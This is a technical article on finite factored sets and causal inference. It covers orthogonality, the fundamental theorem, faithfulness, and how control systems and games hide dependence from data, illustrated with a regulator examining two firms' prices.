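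Statistical independence satisfies symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction, which together define a *semigraphoid*, but it does not always satisfy composition. These axioms do not include intersection, which graphs satisfy. Intersection causes problems for graphs when some variables are functions of others.

Symmetry follows from the definition. Decomposition and composition hold because, within any part of Z, the history of a pair is the union of the two histories, and a set of factors is disjoint from that union exactly when it is disjoint from both histories.

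Weak union depends on another fact about histories. If the histories of X and W share no factor within some part, then also fixing the value of W does not change the history of X. So if X is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W), its history stays the same when we fix W. The history of Y after we fix W lies inside the earlier history of the pair, so it still shares no factor with the history of X.

For contraction, Garrabrant shows that the history of the pair (Y, W) is the union of Y's history and W's histories under each value of Y. X's history shares no factor with Y's, so fixing Y leaves X's history unchanged. By assumption, X's history also shares no factor with W's history under any value of Y, so it shares none with the history of the pair.

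If A is orthogonal to both B and Z, then A is orthogonal to the pair (B, Z) by composition, and therefore to B given Z by weak union. So if A and B are orthogonal, holding Z fixed can entangle them only if Z is entangled with both. For example, a regulator can select markets by the second firm's price alone without creating a false connection to the first firm. In the separate wiring, the match is entangled with both actions, so this result does not rule out entanglement between them when the match is held fixed.

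### Many processes at once

As with plain orthogonality, a process that is orthogonal to each of several others given Z is orthogonal to all of them jointly given Z. A regulator who knows the factors can therefore compare one firm with nine rivals in nine comparisons, without separately checking all 511 possible groups of one or more rivals. If all 45 pairs among the ten firms are orthogonal given Z, then so are any two groups with no firm in common.

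If a firm responds only to the average of its rivals' prices, the history of its own price includes at least one of the factors that help determine that average, so comparing histories pair by pair will still reveal the connection.

Composition applies only when the same variable is held fixed in every comparison. It doesn't apply if a firm is orthogonal to one rival given the newsletter and to another given the oil price. The regulator also can't assume that both results remain true when both variables are held fixed, since holding more fixed can create entanglement.

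### Choosing what to hold fixed

A tester who holds Z fixed accepts any connection that runs entirely through Z. This is reasonable when Z is an outside signal, but Z may instead carry messages between the processes. Suppose the newsletter prints the first firm's price, with occasional misprints, and the second firm sets its price from the newsletter and its own costs, so that it follows the first firm. Given what the newsletter printed, the history of the first price contains only that price's own source and the misprints, while the history of the second contains only the second firm's costs. The prices are therefore still orthogonal given the newsletter, just as they are in the shared wiring.

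The before relation can be used to distinguish this case from the shared wiring, where C is before both actions. Here the newsletter is not before the first price, because the newsletter's history also includes the misprints. But requiring Z to be before both actions isn't enough. In the copying wiring, U1 is before both A and B, and A and B are orthogonal given U1 even though one controller copies the other. Since A = U1, holding U1 fixed also holds A fixed, which leaves no variation in A for B to copy. The same thing happens if a regulator holds costs fixed when comparing a firm that always charges its cost plus ten per cent with a rival that copies its price.

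Holding too little fixed can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the regulator has only a smudged copy of the newsletter, in which an independent error sometimes flips C. Fixing the copied value makes C and the error dependent but does not fix C, so both are in the histories of both actions. In the shared wiring, the controllers then remain entangled, although their only connection is the signal the regulator meant to exclude.

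Fixing more variables can create or remove orthogonality, so it is not safer to fix as many as possible. In the shared wiring, A and B are entangled when we fix nothing and orthogonal when we fix C. If we also fix whether they match, they become entangled again, because that ties U1 to U2. If we then fix U1 as well, every factor is fixed, so both actions are constant and therefore orthogonal.

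## What orthogonality says about probabilities, and what data say about orthogonality

A regulator who knows the factors behind two firms' prices can check whether the prices are orthogonal without any data. More often, the regulator knows the prices but not the factors. Garrabrant proves what he calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets: X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z under every product distribution.

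Independence given Z means that, for all values x, y and z,

P(x, z) × P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) × P(z).

Dividing both sides by P(z)² gives the more familiar rule that, given z, the probability of x and y together is the product of their separate probabilities. The undivided form also holds when P(z) is zero, because both sides are then zero.

The theorem establishes *soundness*, meaning that orthogonal variables are independent under every product distribution, and *completeness*, which is the converse. An older theorem establishes both properties for d-separation in causal graphs, but only for the nodes. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the newer theorem also covers functions of the nodes, such as an average price or whether two prices match.

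### From orthogonality to independence

Soundness follows from the two requirements on a conditional history. Let E be the set of worlds where Z = z, let G be the history of X given E, and let R be the set of all other factors.

By the product requirement, any values that G takes in E can occur with any values that R takes in E, so E is a rectangle, E_G × E_R. Within E, the factors in G determine X, so the worlds where X = x form a smaller rectangle, x_G × E_R, where x_G is the set of values in E_G that produce x.

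If X and Y are orthogonal given Z, the history of Y given E lies within R. The worlds in E where Y = y therefore form the rectangle E_G × y_R, and the worlds where X = x and Y = y form x_G × y_R.

Under a product distribution, the probability of a rectangle is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Therefore

- P(x, z) × P(y, z) = P(x_G) P(E_R) × P(E_G) P(y_R)
- P(x, y, z) × P(z) = P(x_G) P(y_R) × P(E_G) P(E_R)

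The right-hand sides contain the same four terms, so the two products are equal, as independence requires.

The last step fails if the factors are not independent, for example when two firms' costs both follow the price of oil. The firms' prices can then be dependent in the data even though they are orthogonal in the model.

### Turning events into polynomials

Completeness is harder to prove, because the proof has to derive a conclusion about factors from a fact about infinitely many distributions. Garrabrant proves it by replacing probabilities with polynomials. He assigns a letter to each part of each factor and represents a world as the product of the letters for the parts that contain it. An event is then the sum of the products for its worlds, which he calls the event's *characteristic polynomial*.

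For two coins U1 and U2, let p0 and p1 stand for the two values of U1, and q0 and q1 for those of U2. Then

- "U1 is 1" becomes p1q0 + p1q1 = p1(q0 + q1)
- "U1 and U2 match" becomes p0q0 + p1q1
- the set of all four worlds becomes (p0 + p1)(q0 + q1)

Replacing the letters with the probabilities of a product distribution gives the probability of the event.

The first polynomial splits into one piece for each coin because fixing U1 leaves U2 free to vary, while the second does not split because the coins must match. Garrabrant proves that the irreducible pieces of an event's polynomial (those that cannot be split further) correspond to the smallest groups of factors that can vary independently of the rest within the event. A conditional history contains either all of such a group or none of it.

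Write Q(E) for the polynomial of an event E. Garrabrant shows that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when Q(z) divides Q(x, z) × Q(y, z) for all values x, y and z. This is equivalent to requiring that the polynomial

D = Q(x, z) × Q(y, z) − Q(x, y, z) × Q(z)

is zero for all those values, meaning that all its terms cancel. This is the equation for independence with polynomials in place of probabilities.

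The coins show how the equation can hold for some probabilities without holding for the polynomials. Let x be "U1 is 1" and let y be "the coins match", with nothing held fixed. Then D works out as

D = p0 p1 (q0 + q1)(q0 − q1).

This is zero if the second coin is fair, because then q0 = q1. But it is not zero as a polynomial, so the first coin and the match are not orthogonal.

If X and Y are independent given Z under every product distribution, then D is zero whenever the letters take the probabilities of such a distribution. D is also zero for any other positive numbers, because dividing the numbers for each factor by their sum turns them into probabilities and only multiplies D by a positive constant.

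The positive numbers form an *open set*, meaning that the set contains a small region around each of its points. Only the zero polynomial is zero everywhere on an open set. With one letter, a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so it cannot be zero along a whole interval. With several letters, D is a polynomial in one letter whose coefficients are polynomials in the others. Since D is zero along an interval of the first letter, each coefficient must be zero for all values of the remaining letters in an open set. Repeating the argument removes one letter at a time, until the coefficients are just numbers, all of them zero.

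So D is the zero polynomial, and Q(z) divides Q(x, z) × Q(y, z) for all values. Now suppose that some factor b is in the histories of both X and Y given z. Take the irreducible piece of Q(z) whose group contains b. Like a prime number that divides a product, this piece must divide Q(x, z) or Q(y, z). It therefore divides Q(x, z) for every x or Q(y, z) for every y, because otherwise it would divide neither for some x and y. Suppose it divides Q(x, z) for every x. Then learning the value of X puts no new restriction on the factors in the group, so the factors outside the group determine X. This contradicts the assumption that b is in the history of X. In the other case, the same argument applies to Y.

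Garrabrant and colleagues give another proof, part of which is closer to what a regulator might do. Take two product distributions P and P′ that differ only in the probabilities of one factor, such as what the newsletter recommends. An equal mixture of the two is also a product distribution. If x and y are independent under P, P′ and the mixture, then a short calculation shows that

(P(x) − P′(x)) × (P(y) − P′(y)) = 0.

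Changing the newsletter's probabilities can therefore change how often the first firm charges a high price, or how often the second does, but not both. Suppose the newsletter recommends high prices more often in autumn than in spring, nothing else changes, and both firms charge high prices more often in autumn. Even if the firms' prices are independent within each season, they are dependent when the data from both seasons are pooled.

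### What one distribution can establish

If the factors are independent and the prices are orthogonal, the prices will be independent whatever the probabilities of the factors. So if the factors are independent but the prices are dependent, the prices are entangled. But data come from one distribution, and independence under one distribution does not establish orthogonality.

In the shared wiring, A = U1 xor C and B = U2 xor C. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, xor becomes multiplication, so A = U1 × C and B = U2 × C. Let a, b and c be the means of U1, U2 and C in this coding. Because C² is always 1, the mean of A × B is ab. The means of A and B are ac and bc. The covariance of A and B is therefore

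ab − (ac)(bc) = ab(1 − c²).

Two variables with two values each are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. The same method gives the covariance for the other wirings.

| Wiring | Covariance of A and B | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | Always |
| Shared | ab(1 − c²) | U1 or U2 is fair, or C never varies |
| Copying | b(1 − a²) | U2 is fair, or U1 never varies |

Suppose that U1 and U2 each equal 1 with probability 0.1 and that C is fair. Then a and b are 0.8 and c is 0, so in the shared wiring the covariance is 0.64 and the controllers agree 82 per cent of the time. If U1 is fair instead, the covariance is zero whatever b and c are. Both controllers still respond to C every time, but the randomness of U1 hides C's effect on A.

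The rate of agreement can mislead on its own. With the same probabilities, the controllers agree 82 per cent of the time in both wirings, because in both they agree exactly when U1 equals U2. In the separate wiring, each controller chooses 0 nine times out of ten, so two independent controllers would agree 82 per cent of the time. In the shared wiring, each chooses 0 half the time, so independent controllers would agree only 50 per cent of the time. A regulator who counts days with matching prices has to compare that count with the number expected if the firms chose independently, each charging each price as often as its own record shows.

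### Faithfulness

Inferring orthogonality from independence in the data requires a further assumption called *faithfulness*, which says that every independence in the data comes from structure rather than from a coincidence of the probabilities. Mayer makes the same kind of assumption when he supposes that a distribution is in "general position".

The usual argument for faithfulness is that coincidences are extremely rare. In the shared wiring, the possible values of a, b and c fill a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. The covariance is zero only on the planes a = 0 and b = 0 and on the two faces where c is 1 or −1. These surfaces have no volume, so a point chosen at random from the cube has probability zero of landing on one.

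The proof of the fundamental theorem implies that this is true in general. If X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, then D is a nonzero polynomial for at least one choice of x, y and z. The set of points where a nonzero polynomial is zero has *measure zero*, meaning it has no volume. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if X and Y are independent given Z throughout some open set of product distributions, however small, then they are orthogonal given Z.

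This suggests that a regulator can learn more by comparing periods or towns in which the factors' probabilities differ. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a path from one product distribution to another along which each factor's probabilities change at a constant rate. For each choice of values, D is a polynomial in the distance along the path, with degree at most twice the number of factors. With three factors, D is therefore zero at no more than six points, unless it is zero along the whole path.

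The changes must also affect the right factors. In the shared wiring with U1 fair, the covariance stays at zero no matter how much the probabilities of U2 and C change. If U1 and U2 are both fair, both must change before any dependence appears. The processes must keep the same policies while the probabilities change, or the regulator would be comparing different structures.

The argument for faithfulness assumes that the probabilities are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, but they often aren't. People make coins fair on purpose, and they scramble messages with fair bits because the fairness makes the result independent of the message. Optimizing processes can also push probabilities towards the exceptional values where faithfulness fails.

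Near-coincidences are also much more common than exact ones. If a, b and c are drawn uniformly from the cube, the covariance in the shared wiring is between −0.01 and 0.01 about 12 per cent of the time. The fact that exact coincidences have measure zero is therefore little reassurance to someone with limited data.

### Four equally likely worlds

A uniform distribution over four worlds violates faithfulness whatever factors we choose. If we number the worlds 0 to 3, any two of the partitions 01|23, 02|13 and 03|12 are independent, although those two together determine the third.

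At most one of these three independences can be due to orthogonality. If 01|23 were orthogonal to each of the other two partitions, it would be orthogonal to both together, by composition. But the other two together determine 01|23, so it would be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only for a constant. This argument does not depend on which factors produce the four worlds, so adding hidden factors does not change the result. In a model where 01|23 and 02|13 are orthogonal, the other two independences can be coincidences, but the data give no reason to prefer that model to one in which a different pair is orthogonal.

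Garrabrant regards this as a major obstacle to one application he had hoped for. He helped develop logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He wanted to use those probabilities to infer which mathematical facts come before others, in a logical counterpart of causation.

Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π or of the square root of 2 will give each about a 50% chance of being even. They will also consider all four combinations of even and odd equally likely. Garrabrant expects this uniform distribution over four worlds to turn up often in logical induction, at least approximately. A slight bias in a physical coin would reveal which variables are primitive, but a reasonable guess about unknown digits may have no such bias.

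### How much data a test needs

The covariance estimated from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, even when the variables are orthogonal. If A and B are balanced and nearly independent, the standard error of the estimate from n observations is about 1/√n. A covariance of size k reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for evidence of dependence, at about 4/k² observations.

The table applies this to the shared wiring with C fair.

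| Probability that U1 is 1, and that U2 is 1 | Covariance | Observations needed to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | Fewer than 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | About 160 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | About 2,500 |
| 0.49 | 0.0004 | About 25 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

Controllers that act once a second would produce 25 million observations in about 290 days, while firms that set one price a day would take more than 68,000 years. Even with that many observations, the estimate would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because random error is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

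Conditional tests can need even more data. If two firms agree on prices only in bad years, and one year in twenty is bad, the regulator needs a record about twenty times as long to get the same number of useful observations.

A regulator who finds no dependence between the prices can conclude that any covariance is probably below some limit, but not that the prices have no common factor.

### Infinitely many factors

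Garrabrant proved his theorem only for finite sets, so the proof does not cover prices that take a continuous range of values or processes that draw on an endless series of random events. He conjectured that the theorem also holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values, but he expected it to fail for infinitely many factors.

His example uses an infinite sequence of bits, each of which is a factor. Let X be whether every bit is 0, and let Y be whether every bit is 1. Both variables depend on every bit, so Garrabrant did not want to count them as orthogonal. But X and Y are independent under every product distribution, because no product distribution gives positive probability to both all 0s and all 1s, and an event with probability zero is independent of everything.

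Mayer extends the theorem to any family of independent factors, finite or infinite, by fixing a probability distribution, called the *reference measure*, and considering only distributions that give probability zero to the same events. Events of probability zero then have no effect on histories. In Garrabrant's example, at least one of X and Y counts as a constant and has an empty history, so the two are orthogonal and the theorem holds.

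Mayer also shows that the reference measure is necessary. He constructs two factors with continuous values and a variable Z such that each value of Z leaves four possible worlds, which form a rectangle with two possible values for each factor. In a finite set, this would make the factors independent given Z. They are also independent given Z here under a distribution that gives each of the four worlds probability one quarter.

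Under the uniform distribution over the whole space, the two factors are not independent given Z. In one version of the example, each factor has probability 32/63, given Z, of taking a value in the first half of its range. If they were independent, the probability that both do would be about 0.258, but it is 16/63, or about 0.254. So no single definition of history can be correct for both distributions.

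The argument for faithfulness is also different in this setting. Mayer proves that if X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, the distributions that make them independent given Z by coincidence form a closed and nowhere dense set. Arbitrarily small changes to such a distribution can therefore make X and Y dependent, while a small enough change to a distribution where they are dependent never makes them independent. This does not prove that coincidences have probability zero, because a nowhere dense set can have positive volume.

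### Approximate independence

Orthogonality is either true or false, while dependence comes in degrees. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) argues that structural principles can only sometimes justify exact independences, and that causal discovery methods should not have to test for them. The paper uses approximate independences instead. In one of its examples, an unobserved variable U connects Y and Z, and another variable X follows U closely, so holding X fixed makes Y and Z approximately independent.

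The regulator's smudged copy of the newsletter, which leaves A and B entangled in the shared wiring, is a similar case. Suppose that U1 and U2 each equal 1 with probability 0.1, C is fair and the copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Given the copy, the mean of C is 0.98 or −0.98, so the covariance of A and B is 0.64 × (1 − 0.98²), or about 0.025, which is 96 per cent less than the original covariance.

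There appears to be no published approximate version of the fundamental theorem. For plain orthogonality, though, soundness extends easily to factors that are only nearly independent. Suppose some product distribution gives every event a probability within d of its true value. If X and Y are orthogonal, P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y) under that product distribution. Moving to the true distribution changes P(x, y) by at most d and P(x) × P(y) by at most 2d, so they differ by at most 3d. A regulator whose model leaves out a weak connection between two firms' costs can therefore still expect orthogonal prices to be nearly independent.

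Completeness does not extend this way from a single distribution. A small covariance does not imply that a common factor has only a small effect. For example, in the shared wiring with U1 fair, the covariance is zero even though every change in C reverses both actions.

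## Why optimization can hide dependence from the data

Faithfulness is hard to defend for optimizing processes, because they set some of the probabilities and may settle on exactly the values where a dependence disappears. In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes (2008) accept that the usual assumption, that the probabilities come from a smooth distribution, is sometimes unreasonable. They cite an argument that faithfulness is likely to fail in thermostats and other goal-oriented systems.

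Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares the coincidences that break faithfulness to rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line has probability zero of being rational, yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't choose numbers at random. Her main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the cells' ion balance steady. Slugs with poorly balanced pumps tended to die, so the survivors' parameters cluster around the values that make internal salinity independent of external salinity.

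Neither work uses factored sets. The analysis of the next two cases is inferred from Garrabrant's definitions, and no published work on factored sets appears to cover either one.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. A discounter and a department store play this game if the discounter wants their sales to fall in the same week and the department store wants them in different weeks.

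Let q be the probability that the second player chooses heads. The first player wins with probability q by choosing heads and 1 − q by choosing tails. If q is above one half, the first player does best by always choosing heads. The second player then does best by always choosing tails, which gives the first player a reason to switch to tails. The game's one *equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing its own, is for both players to choose heads half the time.

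At equilibrium, the first player wins half the time whether they choose heads or tails, so the winner is statistically independent of the first player's choice. The winner is also independent of the second player's choice, although the two choices together determine the winner. The choices are independent of each other as well. Here the players' own interests produce the same uniform distribution over four worlds as before.

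As before, the three pairs are independent but can't all be orthogonal. The two choices together determine the winner, so if the winner were orthogonal to each choice, its history would be empty and the same player would win in every world. If each player has its own source of randomness, the choices are orthogonal to each other, and the winner's history contains both sources.

The dependence is missing from the data because an opponent could have exploited it. If the second player chose heads 60 per cent of the time, the first player would win 60 per cent of the time with heads and only 40 per cent with tails, and could win more often by favouring heads. Choosing evenly prevents this and also removes the dependence. Players who only come close to equilibrium still leave little evidence. If the second player chooses heads 51 per cent of the time and the first chooses evenly, the dependence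 takes about 10,000 rounds to reach two standard errors.

A player that mixes two actions at equilibrium must expect the same average payoff from each, or it would drop the worse one. When the only payoffs are winning and losing, equal averages mean that both actions have the same probability of winning, so the outcome is fully independent of which one the player takes.

With other payoffs, some dependence can remain. Suppose the first player receives two euros for a match on heads and one for a match on tails, while the second still receives one euro for any mismatch. At equilibrium, the first player chooses evenly and the second chooses heads one third of the time, so the first expects two thirds of a euro from either choice. But the choices match one third of the time when the first player chooses heads and two thirds of the time when it chooses tails. A modest amount of data would reveal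 this dependence, although whether the choices match is still independent of the second player's choice.

### A device that cancels a disturbance

Engineers call a device that holds an outcome steady a regulator. The word "stabilizer" avoids confusion with the official who watches the two firms. Suppose a stabilizer observes a disturbance D and chooses an action R, and the outcome is

T = D xor R xor N,

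where N is a noise bit that the stabilizer can't observe. If its rule is R = D, the action cancels the disturbance and T = N.

If the rule is fixed, the history of T is {N}, so T is orthogonal to D. A causal graph of the same device has arrows into T from both D and R, and the independence of T and D violates faithfulness to that graph. The factored set has no such violation, because it contains no world in which changing D would change T.

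If the rule can vary, it becomes another factor. Suppose the stabilizer uses the right rule 99 per cent of the time and otherwise always outputs 0. When it outputs 0 regardless, T = D xor N, so D is now in the history of T and the two are entangled. If N equals 1 with probability 0.1, the chance that T = 1 is

- 0.100 when D = 0, because both rules then give T = N
- 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 when D = 1

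If D is fair, this difference reaches two standard errors after about 23,000 observations, or 64 years of daily records. If the stabilizer used the wrong rule a tenth as often, it would take about a hundred times as many observations. Improving the stabilizer therefore makes it harder to detect from the data that D can affect T.

### Kennaway's control systems

In *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015), Richard Kennaway argues that control systems violate faithfulness robustly, meaning the correlations stay at zero when the parameters change. A control system, in his sense, uses an energy source to hold a variable near a target, as a thermostat or a car's cruise control does.

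In Kennaway's simplest example, the controlled variable is the sum of the system's output and a disturbance. The output changes at a rate of 100 times the gap between the target and the controlled variable. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds of this system with a fixed target. The disturbance varied on a timescale of about a second, and the system responded in about a hundredth of a second.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
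|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero where there is a direct link, and almost perfect where there is none.

The output is uncorrelated with the controlled variable, however strong the controller is. To see why, set the target to zero, which makes the controlled variable proportional to the output's rate of change. If x is the output and x′ its rate of change, then x × x′ is the rate of change of x²/2. The average of x × x′ over a given period therefore depends only on the values of x at the start and end, and it shrinks to zero as the period grows.

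The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable is small but not zero. Because the output is uncorrelated with the controlled variable, this correlation must equal the ratio of their standard deviations, 1/23.2, or 0.043. Kennaway treats it as indistinguishable from zero because unrelated series of this length often have correlations of up to 0.05. But he also reports that his figures change only in the third decimal place from run to run, so a longer record should reveal the dependence. His claim that more data would not help is right for the output but too strong for the disturbance.

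Measurement problems make the connection harder to find. In another of his simulations, unmeasured disturbances account for a tenth of the variance of the total disturbance. The sum of the output and the measured disturbance then has a correlation of only 0.132 with the controlled variable, compared with 1 when every disturbance is measured. The correlation is this low because the controlled variable varies much less than even this modest noise.

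A ball in a bowl is passive, but it meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system. A steady push holds it off-centre by an amount proportional to the push, so its position reveals the disturbance. A system can therefore have a target without hiding a dependence. In Kennaway's examples, active correction hides the dependence.

His result also suggests where to look for a connection between two firms. Suppose the second firm keeps adjusting its price to hold the average of the two prices at a target. The average will then have almost no correlation with either price, while the two prices will have a correlation close to −1. A regulator can therefore find the connection easily by comparing the prices with each other, but may miss it by comparing each price with the average.

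### When data can reveal a failure of faithfulness

No published reply appears to address Kennaway's paper by name, although Kennaway (2020) restated the argument under the same title. Earlier work by Zhang and Spirtes partly answers the argument by showing that data can sometimes reveal that faithfulness has failed. They call a failure detectable if no causal graph matches all the independences in the data, and undetectable if some wrong graph does.

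One of their detectable cases has the same structure as matching pennies. Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they don't. The bell is independent of each coin but depends on both together, and no causal graph of the three variables fits this pattern. In a factored set, the pattern would violate composition, so a regulator who found it would know at least one of the independences was a coincidence.

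The stabilizer's data contain no such warning. If it always uses the right rule, R equals D, and T is independent of both. The data therefore fit an incorrect graph, with an arrow from D to R and no arrows to or from T. According to Zhang and Spirtes, every undetectable failure involves some cancellation between several causal connections. Here D's direct effect on T cancels its effect through R.

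Kennaway considered whether their method could be extended to his systems, although it covers only graphs without feedback. The method can detect failures only if certain correlations are nonzero. In one example, where the target also varies, he found that six of the twelve correlations were zero. He concludes that the data from each of his systems are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the real one.

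In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) discuss systems that cancel disturbances, such as a bathtub with a steady inflow. If someone enlarges the drain, water leaves faster at first, but the level then falls, and the lower pressure slows the outflow until it equals the inflow again. At equilibrium, the outflow is independent of the drain's size, whatever the other parameters are.

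Blom and Mooij use one graph for the effects of interventions and another for the independences at equilibrium. They show that algorithms that use a single graph for both can draw arrows in the wrong direction.

In a factored set that describes only the equilibrium, the outflow would be orthogonal to the drain, just as T is orthogonal to D under a fixed rule. Faithfulness would hold, but the model would omit the period when the drain affected the outflow. The change would still show in the water level, since a larger drain leaves less water in the bath.

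### Experiments and their costs

An experimenter can make the dependence easier to detect by deliberately changing the rule or the disturbance. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each observation and makes the stabilizer output 0 on heads. The chance that T = 1 is now 0.5 when D = 1 and still 0.1 when D = 0. This difference reaches two standard errors after about 17 observations instead of 23,000. But if T = 1 is a failure, the experiment also raises the overall failure rate from about 10 per cent to 30 per cent.

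In matching pennies, an experimenter could make the second player choose heads 70 per cent of the time. The first player would then win 70 per cent of the time with heads and 30 per cent with tails, and about 20 rounds would be enough to show that the winner depends on the first player's choice. But if the first player notices the change, it will always choose heads, and the data will no longer show this dependence because its choice doesn't vary. The winner would then visibly depend on the second player's choice, so an experimenter who can't stop the players from adapting should check for dependence on both players' choices.

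Changing only the disturbance, D, may reveal less, because T stays the same however D changes if the stabilizer always uses the right rule. That lack of response can itself be evidence. In the Test for the Controlled Variable, which Kennaway explains, the experimenter disturbs a variable in a way that should change it. If the variable barely moves, a control system may be holding it steady, and anything that moves to oppose the disturbance may be that system's output.

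The test works only if the experimenter already knows why the disturbance should have an effect, and only if the disturbance is small and slow enough for the system to counteract. Even then, the result is easy to misread. A candle near a thermostat makes the furnace run less, which cools the rest of the room. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that the furnace could detect candles.

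Kennaway points out that forcing the controlled variable itself to a chosen value means overpowering the system, which may reveal little about how it normally works. An attempt that fails to overpower the system only adds another disturbance. Andersen adds that experimenters need to know which variable to change, over what range, and how quickly to measure the response. Much of this is what they hoped to learn from the experiment. If a system recovers in 50 milliseconds, measurements taken every 500 milliseconds can miss the response.

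A market regulator faces similar problems. If it makes a firm vary its prices at random, the firm may lose sales, and the firm's rival may respond to the experiment by changing its policy.

Without an experiment, a regulator might look for delayed effects in a detailed record of prices. But the preprint *When Dependence Disappears* warns that models with time lags solve only part of the problem, because they still rely on finding dependence in the data. If one variable raises another in some hidden states and lowers it in others, the effects can nearly cancel on average, even after a delay. For example, a firm that follows its rival's price changes in some seasons and moves its prices the opposite way in others could appear almost independent of the rival in a record that doesn't separate the seasons.

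## Inferring order and hidden factors from independence data

Garrabrant describes a way to infer from data which variables come before others. A regulator could apply it to a record of two firms' prices without experimenting on the firms or knowing the factors behind the prices. The regulator would first assume faithfulness, so that independences in the data can count as orthogonalities, and then deduce the order of the variables.

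### Models and databases

Let Ω be the set of worlds that an observer can tell apart, such as the four combinations of A and B. Garrabrant looks for a *factored set model* of Ω rather than a factorization of Ω itself. The model consists of a finite factored set S and a function f that assigns an observable world to each world in S. Two worlds in S may look the same to the observer, so a model can contain hidden factors. For example, the factored set for rain and a wet sidewalk has eight worlds, but someone who sees only the rain and the sidewalk can tell apart only four.

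Every variable on Ω is also a variable on S, because each world in S takes the value of the observable world that f assigns to it. The variable therefore has a history in the model. The function f doesn't have to reach every observable world, so a variable with two values on Ω can be constant in some models.

An *orthogonality database* is a pair of lists of statements, each about three variables X, Y and Z on Ω. The first list contains statements that X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and the second contains statements that they are not. If nothing is held fixed, Z is a constant. A model *fits* the database if every statement on both lists is true in it. The lists don't have to cover every triple of variables, so a regulator can leave out the uncertain ones.

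An order *follows* from a database if it holds in every model that fits, however many hidden factors the model has. A single fitting model in which X is not strictly before Y shows that "X is strictly before Y" doesn't follow. If no model fits, every order follows vacuously, including contradictory ones, so the regulator has to find at least one fitting model before relying on any inference.

### Two bits

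In Garrabrant's first example, a world consists of two bits, X and Y, and V is whether they are equal. The database records that X is orthogonal to V and that V is not orthogonal to itself, which means that V is not constant. A model with X and V as its factors fits both facts.

The proof that X is strictly before Y takes three steps:

- Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
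- X is orthogonal to V, so none of these factors is in h(V). All of h(X) therefore lies in h(Y), and X is before Y.
- X and Y together determine V, so by the same argument all of h(V) lies in h(Y). Since V is not constant, h(V) has at least one factor, which is in h(Y) but not in h(X). X is therefore strictly before Y.

If X is also not constant, then V is strictly before Y too. If we write V as 0 when the bits X and Y are equal and 1 when they differ, then Y is 0 when X and V are equal and 1 when they differ. So if two orthogonal variables both vary, each is strictly before the variable that indicates whether they differ.

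Pearl's basic method could not find this order from X and Y alone, because V is not a node and an arrow in either direction fits two dependent variables equally well.

### Three bits and a hidden factor

The second example adds a third bit, Z. X, Y and V are the same as before, and the database contains six statements:

- X is orthogonal to V.
- X and V are each orthogonal to Z given Y.
- X and V are each entangled with Z when nothing is held fixed.
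- Z is not constant given Y.

We would expect this pattern if Z were an imperfect copy of Y. Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y and that Y is strictly before Z.

The two-bit argument covers the first part. It also shows that h(Y) is the union of h(X) and h(V), since X and V together determine Y.

For the second part, let b be a factor in h(X) and c a factor in h(V). Because these histories don't overlap, there are four worlds that differ only in b and c and contain all four combinations of X and V. Taking b from one of the two worlds where Y = 0 and c from the other gives a world where Y = 1. Mixing the two worlds where Y = 1 in the same way gives a world where Y = 0. So once Y is fixed, no set containing exactly one of b and c can meet the product requirement. This is true for every choice of b and c, so a conditional history given Y contains either all of h(Y) or none of it.

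X still varies when Y is fixed, so X's conditional history contains all of h(Y). Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so Z's conditional history contains none of h(Y). So the factors in h(Y) can change Z only by changing Y.

But X and Z are entangled, so some factor in h(Y) changes Z in some world, and it must change Y at the same time. If all the factors outside h(Y) stay as they are in that world, Z depends only on Y and changes whenever Y does. Every factor that can change Y can therefore also change Z, so h(Y) lies inside h(Z). Z also varies when Y is fixed, so h(Z) must contain a factor outside h(Y). So h(Z) is larger than h(Y), and Y is strictly before Z.

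Garrabrant shows that the database is consistent by giving a model with twelve worlds. Two of its factors are X and V. The third has three values, which set the last bit to 0, set it to 1, or make it a copy of the second bit. An observer who sees 000 can't tell whether the last bit was set to 0 or copied, so this factor is partly hidden.

The hidden part is unnecessary. When Garrabrant posted the example online in the series *Finite Factored Sets*, a commenter proposed a model with only the eight observable worlds. Its factors are X, V and W, where W is whether the second and third bits are equal. The commenter first gave the histories of X and V given Y as {X} and {V}, then agreed that both should be {X, V}. The model fits either way, because the history of Z given Y is {W}.

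The two models treat copying errors differently. In the commenter's model, W is orthogonal to Y, so the third bit is wrong equally often whether the second bit is 0 or 1. In the twelve-world model, the two error rates can differ. The database contains nothing about W, so it doesn't determine which model is right or whether there is a hidden factor. It determines only the order, which is the same in both models.

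### Copying or choosing separately

The two-bit example extends directly to the two controllers, though Garrabrant doesn't apply the method to decision-makers. Let M indicate whether A and B match, and suppose A equals 1 with probability 0.7.

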